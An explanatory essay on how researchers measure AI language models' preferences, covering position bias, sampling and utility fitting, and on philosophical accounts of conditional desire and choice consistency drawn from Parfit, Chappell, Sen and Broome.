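# Context-Conditional Desires and Unstable Preferences in AI Systems

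## Two ways in which a preference can vary

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that produce text one piece at a time. These assistants constantly make choices, such as how long an answer should be, which of two tasks to take on, and what to recommend. Researchers collect these choices to find out what the systems prefer, but they keep finding that the choices change from one request to the next. Sometimes this happens because the system wants different things in different circumstances, and sometimes because the answer just follows the phrasing of the question and doesn't reflect anything the system wants.

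Two assistants might each choose the short answer half the time. One chooses it for code reviews but not for essays. The other switches between short and long answers when a user rephrases the same request, so "review this function" gets two lines and "could you look over this function?" gets two pages. Their overall rates of short answers are the same, but someone who worked with both for a week would notice the difference, because only the first is easy to plan around.

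### Preference and desire

A preference here is a disposition to choose one option over another, and it implies nothing about consciousness or feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preference as a comparison, in which an agent ranks X above Y, whereas a desire concerns one thing at a time. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but research on language models stays fairly close to his proposal because researchers can count choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, credit models with preferences because they reliably pick certain tasks over others. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) defines preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. Both accounts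 require stability, but a choice that varies can still come from a stable disposition if that disposition includes a condition.

The simplest and most widely held theory of desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes it, is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, judgments of goodness, attention or learning. The action-based theory is the easiest to apply to a program, because we can observe a program's actions but not any pleasure it might have.

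Philosophers call a desire that persists while inactive a standing desire. For example, someone may want new skates for three months but think about them only now and then. An assistant could likewise have a standing desire for brevity in code reviews while it is writing an essay. This desire would also be conditional, applying only when some condition holds.

The simple action-based theory has a well-known defect. It implies that a woman who stutters desires to stutter, because she is disposed to do so. Its defenders therefore usually add that the agent must be disposed to take whatever actions it believes will bring about what it desires. This condition is useful for testing models. Suppose a model must answer "A" or "B", and the short answer is option A. If the model wants the short answer, its reply should change to "B" when the short answer moves to B. If it replies "A" in both cases,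 its disposition is closer to a stutter than to a desire for the short answer.

### Structure, artefacts and randomness

Variation in a model's choices can come from three sources. Conditional structure is variation that follows a relevant feature of the context, such as the task, the audience or the stakes. An observer can predict it in new cases, such as an assistant's next code review after seeing fifty others. A systematic artefact is also predictable, but it follows a feature that should not matter, such as which option comes first. Random variation follows no feature of the prompt, so the same prompt sent twice can get different answers. "Noise" refers to both artefacts and random variation.

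A pattern in a model's choices can be systematic without being a preference in the sense that matters, so the word "noise" should cover more than whatever remains once all the patterns have been found. A habit of picking the first option, for example, is highly predictable but is not a desire. An observer who knows of the habit can forecast every answer without knowing which outcome the model would bring about if it had to act. Even if the model could be said to want to print the letter "A", that desire would be about letters and would have no bearing on code reviews.

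Randomness in behaviour does not rule out a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who wants a child to do well and acts on that desire more readily when wide awake than when sleepy. The desire seems to stay the same while its effect on behaviour changes. Wording and context also cannot always be separated. A curt request may be a sign that the user is in a hurry, and an assistant that answers curtly is then responding to the user's circumstances through the wording.

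### Why the same prompt can bring different answers

The prompt is the text that a model receives, and the context is the set of circumstances in which the choice takes place, many of which the prompt describes. From the prompt the model computes a number for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Software turns the numbers into probabilities and, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, draws the next token in a weighted lottery. The draw is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the lottery favours the front-runner. If only "A" and "B" are possible, with numbers x and y, then at temperature T

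P("A") = exp(x/T) / (exp(x/T) + exp(y/T))

where exp means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. With a full vocabulary the bottom line adds up the same term for every token. Take x = 2 and y = 1. At temperature 1 the model answers "A" 73% of the time, at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. As the temperature approaches zero "A" wins every draw.

In practice, a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes the intended randomness of sampling from unintended randomness, which arises because servers process many users' requests together and send them to different chips, slightly changing the computed numbers. Some models also ignore the temperature setting. DeepSeek's documentation warns that temperature has no effect on its reasoning model, which writes out long working before it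 answers. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a small check in which DeepSeek's R1, given the same prompt twice at temperature zero, reached the same answer by visibly different derivations. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that unintended randomness matters for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. A single answer is therefore poor evidence when the choice is close.

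### Forced choice and position bias

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave the model descriptions of two states of the world, labeled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to respond with only the letter. For most of their experiments, they sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0. They also showed every pair in both orders and pooled the counts.

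Researchers swap the options because of position bias, the tendency to favour an option for where it stands. The term covers favouring either the first position or the letter "A", which are easy to confuse because "A" comes first in most tests. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that the letter usually matters more, and concludes that permuting the options is the only workable remedy for models that can be reached only through a company's servers. Newer protocols go further, such as the one in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which presents every pair in both orders, under several rewordings and with randomised labels.

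*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed when the correct answer was moved to different positions. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy varied by 56.9 percentage points in the worst set-up. For GPT-5.2, the variation averaged 4.4 points in English but reached 20.8 in Chinese, and a DeepSeek model that reasoned at length before answering showed very little. A model that knows the correct answer strongly favours one option, but models often have no such strong leaning on questions of preference.

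*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that position bias affects models' choices more when their preferences are weaker. The models chose between two investments. When one investment was better on both return and risk, position determined none of the 1,260 choices. It determined 14% of choices when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% when the two investments were equally good by the model's own fitted scale.

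Presenting the options in both orders removes position bias from a model's average score, but the model is still biased. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) compare such a model to a student who marks the first option on every paper without reading it. If the examiner swaps the options on half the papers, the student scores exactly 50% and appears to have balanced judgement. Won, Jang and Kim found a similar result on one dilemma, for which they drew 20 answers from each model in each order. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so it scored 50%. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options moved and so chose the same side 93% of the time. They recommend that anyone who reports such a score also report how often the model gives the same letter in both orders.

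The meaning of a locked letter, where a model picks the same letter in both orders, is disputed. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as indifference. Offered a car or $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, so at some amount in between, the two must be worth about the same to it. Their fitted scores also predicted held-out choices better when they averaged over both orders. This is good evidence for that example, but I doubt that indifference explains every case. Won and colleagues got rid of most locked letters without changing the options. Through a client that left it little room to reason, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same letter in both orders on all 18 of their dilemmas. With room to reason, it did so on only four, and its choices became far more one-sided. If the model had been indifferent, reasoning should not have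 had this effect, unless the reasoning itself created the preference. Won and colleagues do not claim that the reasoned answers are the model's real values. Until someone has checked for a locked letter, a 50% result may mean that the model is indifferent or that it never engaged with the question.

### From choices to scores

Repeated choices give a percentage for each pair of options. To get from there to one scale for all options, researchers fit a utility model, which gives each option a score so that the scores predict how often a model chooses it. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, set out the two standard versions. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, options A and B have scores a and b, and

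P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

In a Bradley-Terry model, an option has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, and a 75% chance if its score is 1.1 higher. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The older Thurstone model instead treats each option's score as a draw from a bell curve with its own average and spread, and the option with the higher draw is chosen. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) notes that the two models give nearly identical estimates in practice.

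The Bradley-Terry formula has the same form as the formula for temperature. For one-letter answers, a lower temperature therefore makes the choices more lopsided and widens the gaps between fitted scores, even though the model and its ranking of the options stay the same. When Mazeika and colleagues refitted the scores of two OpenAI models at several temperatures, the average scores correlated at above 0.99. This is compatible with wider gaps, because stretching the scores doesn't affect their correlation.

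A single score per option also can't represent a preference that depends on context. If we fit one scale to all of the code-review assistant's behavior, short and long answers get equal scores, just as they do for the assistant whose preference changes with the phrasing.

### What a consistency evaluation measures

A consistency evaluation scores how far a model's answers agree across prompts. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for giving models personality tests, is a typical example. It gave seven models a questionnaire while varying the temperature, option wording, option order, instructions and paraphrasing. None of these changes is meant to give a model a reason to answer differently, so disagreement can fairly safely be treated as noise. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principle a model states with the choices it makes once the prompt adds a situation. A mismatch here is harder to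 interpret. The new wording alone may have changed the answer, or the principle may always have had an exception for that situation, and a single agreement percentage doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A preference that depends on context can still be predicted once the context is known. An operator who knows that an assistant prefers brevity in code reviews can predict that it will be brief in the next one, even if the request is phrased in a way nobody has tried. If the preference is unstable, and the operator knows only that the assistant makes the same choice half the time, there is no basis for predicting its next choice.

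This distinction also matters for deciding whether a system wants anything. When we say that a system wants something, we explain many different actions by one aim. If its choice changes with each rephrasing, there may be no such aim. Choices that change with the task don't raise this doubt, because one aim may require different choices in different tasks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that current models' preferences shift substantially more with the setting in which the models work than with rewording or repeated sampling. A low agreement score that pools several settings is therefore weak evidence that a model has no preferences.

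## What a conditional desire is

An assistant that wants brevity in code reviews but not in essays has a conditional desire, but calling it conditional doesn't specify what the condition does. The condition might be part of what the assistant wants, it might limit where the desire applies, or it might only cause the desire to come and go. Philosophers have mostly explored these possibilities through examples about dinner, swimming and ice cream. The differences seem small unless the agent can influence whether the condition is met.

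### An object and a condition

Most philosophers start from the idea that a desire relates a person to one proposition, meaning something that can be true or false. The desire is satisfied if the proposition comes true and frustrated otherwise. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, calls this the standard view.

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued against the standard view in "Desires" (*Mind*, 2008). Shaw reconstructs their argument using the example of Tom, who wants to eat and then loses the desire. On the standard view, Tom's earlier desire is satisfied if he eats anyway to avoid offending his host, and frustrated if he goes to bed instead. McDaniel and Bradley find both conclusions plainly wrong, because Tom gains nothing he had wanted by eating an unwelcome meal and misses nothing by going to bed.

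On one account, a desire relates a person to two propositions: the object, which is what the person wants, and the condition. When the condition holds, the desire is satisfied if the object is true and frustrated if it is false. When the condition fails, the desire is cancelled. A conditional bet works the same way. If two people bet on a match provided that it doesn't rain, and it rains, the bet is off and neither wins or loses. An ordinary desire also has a condition, but a trivial one that always holds.

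The philosopher Richard Chappell discussed the paper in a blog post, *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), and gave the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. There is no Santa, yet it seems odd to call the child's desire thwarted. Tom's case is more complicated, because the condition on his desire is that he still has it. That desire is itself conditional, so the condition has to mention it again. McDaniel and Bradley need a more elaborate formula to handle this, and Shaw counts the complexity against them.

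Some philosophers, including Stephen Schiffer and Ingmar Persson, have tried to treat a desire like Tom's as a desire for a single proposition that contains the condition. In the simplest version, Tom wants it to be true that if he still wants to eat, he eats. But on the simplest logical reading of "if", a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so Tom could satisfy this desire just as well by taking a pill that killed his appetite as by eating dinner. More careful versions exist, but McDaniel and Bradley offer counterexamples to many of them.

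Another way to keep one proposition is to join the condition and the object with "and". Tom would then want both to eat and to still want to eat, so losing his appetite would frustrate his desire, which is again the wrong result. Some desires do have this form, though. A student in Chappell's class gave the example of wanting tea on the condition that there is sugar. Chappell replied that this is more plausibly an unconditional desire for tea and sugar, because a lack of sugar thwarts it. He tests for this by asking whether going without the object is in some way bad from the desiring person's point of view.

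For code reviews, the three analyses give these results:

| What the assistant wants | Brief review | Long review | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| That there be a review and that it be brief | satisfied | frustrated | frustrated |
| That if there is a review, it be brief | satisfied | frustrated | satisfied |
| Brevity, on condition that there is a review | satisfied | frustrated | cancelled |

The rows differ only in the last column, and watching the assistant write a thousand reviews would give no evidence about which row is right.

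A conditional desire might also be just a preference for having the object over not having it, given the condition. McDaniel and Bradley hold that a conditional desire implies such a preference, but that the preference doesn't imply the desire. In Chappell's example, someone stuck with a craving for chocolate would be better off eating some, and may prefer to, without having any desire for chocolate, even a conditional one. When Chappell asked what the desire adds to the preference, Ben Bradley answered in the comments that it was hard to say exactly, but that a desire is "something warmer", more like an urge. An observer who has only an agent's choices to go on can learn about the preference from them, but it is unclear what they could reveal about this warmth.

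A desire can be outweighed without being conditional. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that an ordinary desire, such as wanting Bob to be happy, is conditional on its not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell disagreed. He would still want Bob to be happy in that case, and would still lament Bob's unhappiness, but he would want to avoid the deaths more. His desire would be outweighed, whereas a desire for ice cream that has passed leaves nothing to lament. Bradley conceded that outweighing was the better explanation of Bob's case.

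### Desires that depend on their own persistence

Tom's desire is of the kind that Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described as implicitly conditional on its own persistence. In Parfit's example, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still want to swim by then. He expects many desires to work like this when we believe that fulfilling them would satisfy us, because fulfilling them would bring no satisfaction once we had lost the desire.

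Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train and, by the end of the journey, strongly wanting her to succeed. He knows they will never meet again and his desire won't last, but he wants her to succeed even if he has stopped caring by then. He also reports that between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later came to want something else. We can find out which kind of desire someone has by asking them now whether they want the thing even if they later stop wanting it.

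Whether a desire is conditional may have no clear answer if the person has never considered it. In *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), Chappell discusses a child who wants to be a fireman. The desire looks conditional on still wanting the job as an adult. Chappell reports the philosopher Liz Harman's suggestion that many such desires are really unconditional, and that the child just assumed the wish would last. Chappell prefers to call the desire conditional, because that explains why an adult who no longer wants to be a fireman is no worse off for working in an office.

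Shaw thinks these examples don't require a second proposition, because the word "satisfied" has several meanings. It can mean that the thing wanted came true. It can mean that a state of desire has a true content, much as a belief does. Or it can mean that the desire came to its normal end, as hunger does when a person eats until full. A desire can be satisfied in one of these senses but not in another. Someone with an insatiable hunger may be eating, so the content of the desire is true, but the desire doesn't end. A pill that erases hunger ends the desire, but not in the normal way.

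Shaw then returns to the dinner Tom ate out of politeness. If "satisfied" means that what Tom wanted came true, his desire was satisfied, because he did eat, and McDaniel and Bradley are wrong to deny it. If it means that the desire came to its normal end, they are right that it wasn't satisfied, because it had already ended before the meal. But the standard view is about truth, so it doesn't imply that the desire was satisfied in this second sense. The contradiction appears only if the meaning of "satisfied" changes partway through the argument. When Tom goes to bed, the proposition that he eats is false and his desire didn't end normally, so it went unsatisfied in both senses. If "frustrated" means something stronger, such as a feeling of frustration, defenders of the standard view can use "unsatisfied" instead and keep their view.

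Shaw instead uses the reasons that desires provide to distinguish the moonlight swim from desires that still matter after the person has lost them. Once someone no longer wants a swim, nobody has a reason to make sure they get one. But if Alice wanted David Bowie's "Heroes" played at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it even though she no longer wants anything.

The reply works well for Tom, but it relies on his desire having ended, so it is less clear that it works for code reviews. An assistant can keep its standing desire for brief reviews through a week without seeing any code, and the week doesn't seem to frustrate that desire. A defender of the standard view could say that the assistant wants any review to be brief, and that a week without reviews satisfies this desire because no review was long. This is consistent, if a little strained. Shaw claims only that the published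 examples don't force anyone to accept McDaniel and Bradley's account, and allows that the account may still be worth having for the other puzzles they use it to solve.

Intuitions about the word "satisfied" will probably not settle this. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) points to another source of evidence, what an agent is disposed to do. If two analyses disagree about whether a week without reviews is as good as a week of short ones, an agent's choices to accept or refuse reviews can show which analysis fits.

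### How much a condition changes what something is worth

Decision theorists approach conditional desire with numbers. The philosopher Richard Bradley, who is not the Bradley of "Desires", starts from a function V that gives the desirability of any proposition. In Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, the desirability of B on the supposition that A is true is

V(B|A) = V(AB) − V(A)

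where AB means that both are true. The formula takes what A and B are worth together and subtracts what A is worth by itself. What remains is the difference that B makes when A holds.

Suppose the assistant finds reviews a chore. No review is worth 0 to it, a brief review −1 and a long one −5. It thinks a review is equally likely to be brief or long, so a review is worth −3 on average. Given a review, the conditional desirability of brevity is then −1 − (−3) = 2, and the conditional desirability of length is −5 − (−3) = −2. Brevity is desirable given a review, even though a brief review is worse than no review.

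Now suppose the assistant enjoys reviews, so a brief one is worth 9 and a long one is worth 5. The prospect of a review is worth 7, and brevity given a review is still worth 9 − 7 = 2. The formula subtracts the value of the condition because we want to measure the desire for brevity in code reviews rather than the desire for code reviews.

Because V(A) depends on what the agent expects, conditional desirability does too. If the assistant that finds reviews a chore is 90% confident that any review will be brief, the prospect of a review is worth −1.4, and the conditional desirability of brevity drops from 2 to 0.4. The assistant still cares about brevity as much as before, but it already expects a brief review, so getting one would be only a small improvement on that prospect. The gap between a brief review and a long one is 4 points in every version of the example, so it is a better guide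 to how much brevity matters than either number alone.

The philosopher James Joyce objects to removing the value of the condition. On Bradley's measure, a review has a desirability of zero once we suppose there is one, whether the assistant loves reviews or hates them. Joyce thinks that things we take for granted can still be good or bad, so he prefers an absolute measure, on which a brief review keeps its full value of −1 or 9 when we suppose there is a review.

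Joyce also argues that agents need absolute values to choose. Imagine someone deciding between birdwatching and surfing without knowing whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. In Joyce's view, this person must compare how good it would be for the friend to bring binoculars supposing they go birdwatching with how good it would be supposing they go surfing. Bradley replies that the decision needs no such comparison. If birdwatching with binoculars is worth 10, birdwatching with a wetsuit is worth 2, and the friend is equally likely to bring either, then birdwatching is worth 6. If surfing comes to 4 by the same method, the person should go birdwatching. Bradley accepts that people can compare desirabilities across suppositions by working out each and seeing which is larger. He objects only to building the theory on such comparisons, because making them already requires at least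 rough numbers.

Part of the disagreement is about where to set zero on the scale. Wolfgang Schwarz regards a scale's zero and unit as conventional, so he warns against drawing substantive conclusions from the choice of scale. Both measures place a brief review 4 points above a long one, so they give the same prediction of what the assistant will do once a review is under way. Bradley's conditional measure is unsuitable for deciding whether to have a review at all, and he would use the ordinary value of each situation instead.

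### Five ways to want brevity only in code reviews

English does not mark some of these differences. In slides titled *Conditional desires*, the linguist Kai von Fintel distinguishes three readings of sentences that combine "if" with "want". "If April lives in Bolivia, she wants to live in Bolivia" is about the desires April has if she lives there. "If I become a zombie, I want you to shoot me" expresses a desire the speaker has now, and we can read it as a desire for a conditional to be true.

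On the remaining reading, which von Fintel calls a restricted desire, a person ranks only the outcomes in which the condition holds. For example, Dawn is playing roulette and has bet on 8 and 11. If the number is odd, she wants it to be 11, because 11 is the best odd number for her. This is different from wanting an ordinary conditional to be true. If 8 comes up, Dawn has won, but it may be false that the number would have been 11 if it had been odd, since it might have been 7.

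"The assistant wants brevity only in code reviews" is at least as ambiguous. Five structures could produce short reviews and long essays. To tell them apart, we can let the assistant accept or decline review requests, some of which leave the length up to the assistant and some of which include a template that forces a long review. We can also change what the assistant believes about the readers of its reviews, for example by convincing it that they now want detail.

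#### A conditional desire for brevity

On the restricted reading, the assistant's desire ranks brief reviews above long ones and implies nothing about whether a review should take place. An assistant with only this desire has no reason to accept or decline either kind of request, even though having to use the long template would frustrate the desire.

This may seem too strict. In the comments under his post, Chappell wonders whether a conditional desire also implies preferring satisfaction to cancellation. It might, if conditional desires are like bets, since winning a bet is better than having it called off. The assistant would then seek out reviews that it could keep brief, and presumably also decline the long template, as a bettor would rather call off a bet than lose it. But someone who wants to be shot if they become a zombie doesn't prefer being a shot zombie to never becoming one.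 Chappell could answer that a separate desire not to become a zombie explains that preference. Even so, it seems cleaner to leave any attraction to the condition out of the conditional desire, and treat a fondness for short reviews as a further desire that an agent may or may not have.

New beliefs about readers make no difference here. The assistant wants reviews to be brief, whatever their readers want, so it stays brief.

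#### An unconditional desire that reviews be brief

Like the speaker in the zombie example, this assistant wants a conditional to be true, namely that if there is a review, it is brief. This is true if the only review is brief and also if there are no reviews, so the assistant is indifferent between writing a brief review and writing none. It has a reason to decline the long template, because declining prevents a long review. It would also have a reason to stop other people from writing long reviews if it could, unless its desire is only about its own reviews.

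The forced long review is therefore the best way to distinguish this desire from a strictly conditional one. If Chappell's suggestion is right, the test has to use the review that can be brief instead. An assistant with a conditional desire would accept that review, while one with the unconditional desire would still be indifferent to it. Neither assistant changes the length of its reviews when its beliefs about readers change.

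#### A wish to serve the reader

Here the assistant wants to give readers what helps them, and it believes that people reading code reviews are busy while people reading essays want depth. It has no particular attachment to brevity. In Chappell's *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), wanting something purely for what it brings is an instrumental desire, and anything that brings the same result would do as well. If a diagram helped busy programmers more than a short text, the assistant would draw one.

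Whether the assistant accepts a request depends on whether a review would help anyone. It might agree to fill in the long template if even a long review would be useful, and turn down a short, easy review that nobody needed. If it comes to believe that its readers are trainees who want every step explained, it will write long reviews. This is the only one of the five in which a new belief about readers is enough to give the assistant a reason to write longer reviews.

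Philosophers disagree about whether to call an assistant's preference for short reviews a desire when it wants brevity only as a means to something else. Chappell thinks that only ultimate desires, meaning desires for things wanted for their own sake, are philosophically interesting, and sees little point in counting desires for the means as well. But desires for means can matter a good deal for predicting behaviour, since the assistant does prefer short reviews as long as it holds the beliefs behind that preference.

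#### A general desire for brevity, outweighed in essays

The assistant might want everything it writes to be brief but have a stronger desire for essays to be thorough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can have a desire and not act on it because they desire something else more. The assistant still wants to be brief while it writes a long essay, just as Chappell still wants Bob to be happy.

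This assistant has a reason to accept a review if doing so gets it out of writing an essay, because it can be brief in a review without giving up thoroughness. It also has a reason to decline the long template. The clearest evidence would come from its choice between two equally thorough essay drafts of different lengths. It should choose the shorter one, while an assistant that wants brevity only when reviewing has no reason to favour either.

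Suppose an AI system wants to write brief reviews and thorough essays. Telling it that readers of reviews want detail doesn't remove its desire for brevity, so its reviews stay short unless it also cares about pleasing those readers. New beliefs about essay readers could change its writing more. If it wanted thorough essays only because it thought readers valued them, and it learned that they didn't, its essays would become as short as its reviews.

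#### A desire that comes and goes

The last assistant acquires a desire for brevity when it starts a review and loses that desire when it turns to an essay. It resembles April, who may have no wish to live in Bolivia until she moves there. Its choices about reviews depend on when it makes them. While writing an essay, it has no desire for brevity, so it won't bother to decline a long template for tomorrow's review. In the middle of a review, it might decline that template, and if its new desire is for brevity in general, it might even agree to keep its next essay short.

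Before the moon rises, Parfit's swimmer already wants to swim later if the desire lasts, and so has a reason to pack a towel. An agent that doesn't have the desire yet has no such reason to prepare, unless it also cares about satisfying desires it expects to have.

How the assistant's desire for short text responds to a change in its beliefs depends on what triggers the desire. Chappell calls a desire contingent when its existence depends on an expectation that forms no part of what the person wants. In his example, someone who gets brain-freeze every time they eat ice cream develops an aversion to it, and still has the aversion after learning how to avoid the pain. If starting a review triggers the assistant's desire directly, new information about readers won't change it. If the belief that readers are busy triggers it, correcting that belief may remove the desire, and the assistant will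 look just like one that wants to serve its readers. Offering a useful diagram instead of short text could distinguish the two assistants, because the diagram would satisfy only the one that wants to serve its readers.

Contingent and conditional desires are also easy to confuse. Suppose someone eats a peach, believing there will be no more for months, and days later learns that peaches are plentiful. Chappell insists that they got what they wanted, because the belief caused the desire but wasn't a condition on it. If the desire had been conditional on the shortage, eating the peach wouldn't have fulfilled it. A commenter on his post argued for a mixed case, in which the person gets the object but not what they wanted it for. Either way, correcting the belief before they ate would remove the desire for the peach, so the difference is hard to see in behaviour.

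### Which of these are one stable state

Four of the five assistants keep the same desires when they move from a review to an essay. The one with a conditional desire still ranks brief reviews above long ones. The one with an unconditional desire still wants any review to be brief. The one with an outweighed desire still wants brevity, but less than thoroughness.

The assistant that wants to serve its readers also has a stable desire, but its preference for short reviews can reverse if its beliefs about what serves them change. An observer who saw only the reversal could mistake it for a change in what the assistant ultimately wants, which is a reason to measure an agent's beliefs separately from its choices.

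The assistant whose desire comes and goes has a lasting mechanism that produces the desire in one setting and removes it in another. If the mechanism is reliable, the assistant's choices are as predictable as those of the other four, and it has a stable preference in the sense of a disposition to choose short reviews. But it has no lasting desire behind that preference, so it won't plan for brevity in advance. One could describe this as a single desire with a very long list of conditions, but without some limit on which conditions are admissible, one could describe any sequence of whims as a settled desire in the same way.

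## When a change of preference counts as inconsistency

Economists and decision theorists have a similar problem. Their theories include formal axioms that a consistent chooser should obey. The economist Amartya Sen argued, most famously with an example about an apple, that we can't check a record of choices against such axioms without knowing what the chooser wants. If he is right, we can't find out whether an assistant's preferences are unstable just by counting violations.

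### The last apple

A guest at dinner can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She would like the apple but takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

Her choices break an axiom known as condition α. Write C(S) for what a person chooses from a set of options S. Condition α requires that

if S is part of a larger set T, and y is in S, and y is in C(T), then y is in C(S).

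In other words, if she chooses something from a long menu, she should still choose it from a shorter menu that includes it. This seems hard to deny. If the tallest person in a city lives on your street, that person is also the tallest on your street. But the guest's choices are

C({nothing, apple 1, apple 2}) = {apple 1}

C({nothing, apple 1}) = {nothing}

Removing the second apple, which she wasn't going to eat, changes her choice between the other two options. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) point out in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* that this violates most of the standard consistency conditions, including Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference. That axiom implies that someone who picks y when x is available won't pick x alone when y is available.

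Yet there is nothing wrong with the guest's choices. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. We need to know about the guest's manners to make sense of her choices and distinguish them from those of someone who picks at random.

In another of Sen's examples, the extra option gives the chooser information. Someone invited to tea by a distant acquaintance prefers going to staying at home, but he stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Suppose tea in an ordinary house is worth 10 to him, staying at home 0, and tea in a house where people take cocaine −20. If he is 90% sure that the house is ordinary, the invitation is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so he accepts. When he is offered cocaine, he learns that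 people take it in this house, and the value of tea there drops to −20. He assigns the same values to the three outcomes throughout, so only his beliefs have changed.

Both effects could occur in tests of language models. If a researcher adds a very long option to a choice between a short and a medium answer, the medium answer is no longer the longest available, which may change what kind of option it is. The extra option may also suggest that the user is willing to read a lot. A model that then switches from short to medium violates condition α, but the switch alone is weak evidence that its preferences are unstable.

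### How finer descriptions remove inconsistency

Bossert and Suzumura keep the axioms but add norms to the theory. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option the norm forbids choosing from that menu. The guest's list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple from {nothing, apple 1}. If she chooses the best permitted option, a ranking of apples above nothing explains both of her choices.

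With this norm fixed, some choices still count as inconsistent under the theory. A guest who took nothing from a basket of two apples but took one from a basket of three would be inconsistent, because the norm against taking the last apple applies in neither case. But Bossert and Suzumura deliberately place almost no restrictions on what a norm can be. Someone could therefore take any set of choices and write a norm that forbids everything the person didn't choose, which would make every choice the best permitted option. Nothing in the formal theory excludes such a norm, although Bossert and Suzumura don't endorse arbitrary norms.

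The philosopher John Broome raised the same problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using an example that Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs. Maurice would rather stay home than go to Rome. He would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But offered a choice between mountaineering and staying home, he goes mountaineering. With H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences form a cycle:

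H > R > M > H

This breaks transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers H to R and R to M must prefer H to M. Maurice replies that we have misdescribed his options. Staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas staying home when he could have gone to Rome would not. If Hr is staying home after turning down Rome, and Hm is staying home after turning down mountaineering, his preferences are

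Hr > R > M > Hm

and the cycle has gone.

Maurice's explanation is believable, but the method would work just as well if it weren't. He makes three choices, each between two options. If we label each option with the alternative it was paired with, we get six different options, each appearing in only one choice. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an option, so his choices can't violate it. Broome asks of this method, "Where will it all end?" It would also excuse someone who chose by tossing a coin.

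Mamou calls this the emptiness problem, and others would call it a triviality problem. It applies to the assistant whose answers change length when a user rephrases a request. We could say that the assistant has a settled preference for writing short reviews when asked bluntly and long ones when asked politely. If it then gave a short review in response to a polite request on a Friday, we could add the day of the week to the conditions of the preference.

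### Which differences may count

Broome's answer is a principle of individuation under which two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple leaves none for anyone else, and it is rational to care about that, so it is a different outcome from taking one of two apples. If nothing about the wording of a request makes it rational to want a longer review, a long review is the same outcome however the user asks for it.

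Broome also offers an alternative, which he calls a requirement of indifference. We may describe outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between two of them unless some difference makes it rational to prefer one. For Maurice, this could mean keeping Hr and Hm separate but requiring him to value them equally. Hr is above Hm in his redescribed ranking, so this requirement would bring back the cycle.

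Mamou takes Broome's principle to imply that Hr and Hm are the same outcome. This holds only if it is irrational to mind looking like a coward, and many people would say it isn't. On Mamou's account, Broome himself doesn't begin by judging whether Maurice is rational. People who accept the principle can still disagree about whether it is irrational for Maurice to mind, and so about whether Hr and Hm are the same outcome.

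The main objection to this approach is that we have to decide what it is rational to care about before we can test for consistency. Many decision theorists follow Hume in thinking that reason doesn't tell us what to want. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. On the moderate version of this view, any preference is acceptable as long as it fits with the person's other preferences and doesn't rest on a false belief. Consistency was supposed to be a neutral test that people with very different values could all pass, and it isn't neutral if it depends on a decision about what is rational to care about. Two researchers could score the same set of answers from a model differently for consistency because they disagree about whether a model has any reason to care who is asking.

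Broome accepts this consequence, and argues that a moderate Humean who rejects it must allow any pattern of practical preferences. Mamou disagrees. In his view, we can use decision theory to assess preferences only after someone has described the options, and we must assume that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim that both the three-option and four-option descriptions are complete. He is inconsistent if the three-option description is complete, but not if the four-option one is. We would need a separate theory of representation to decide which description is right.

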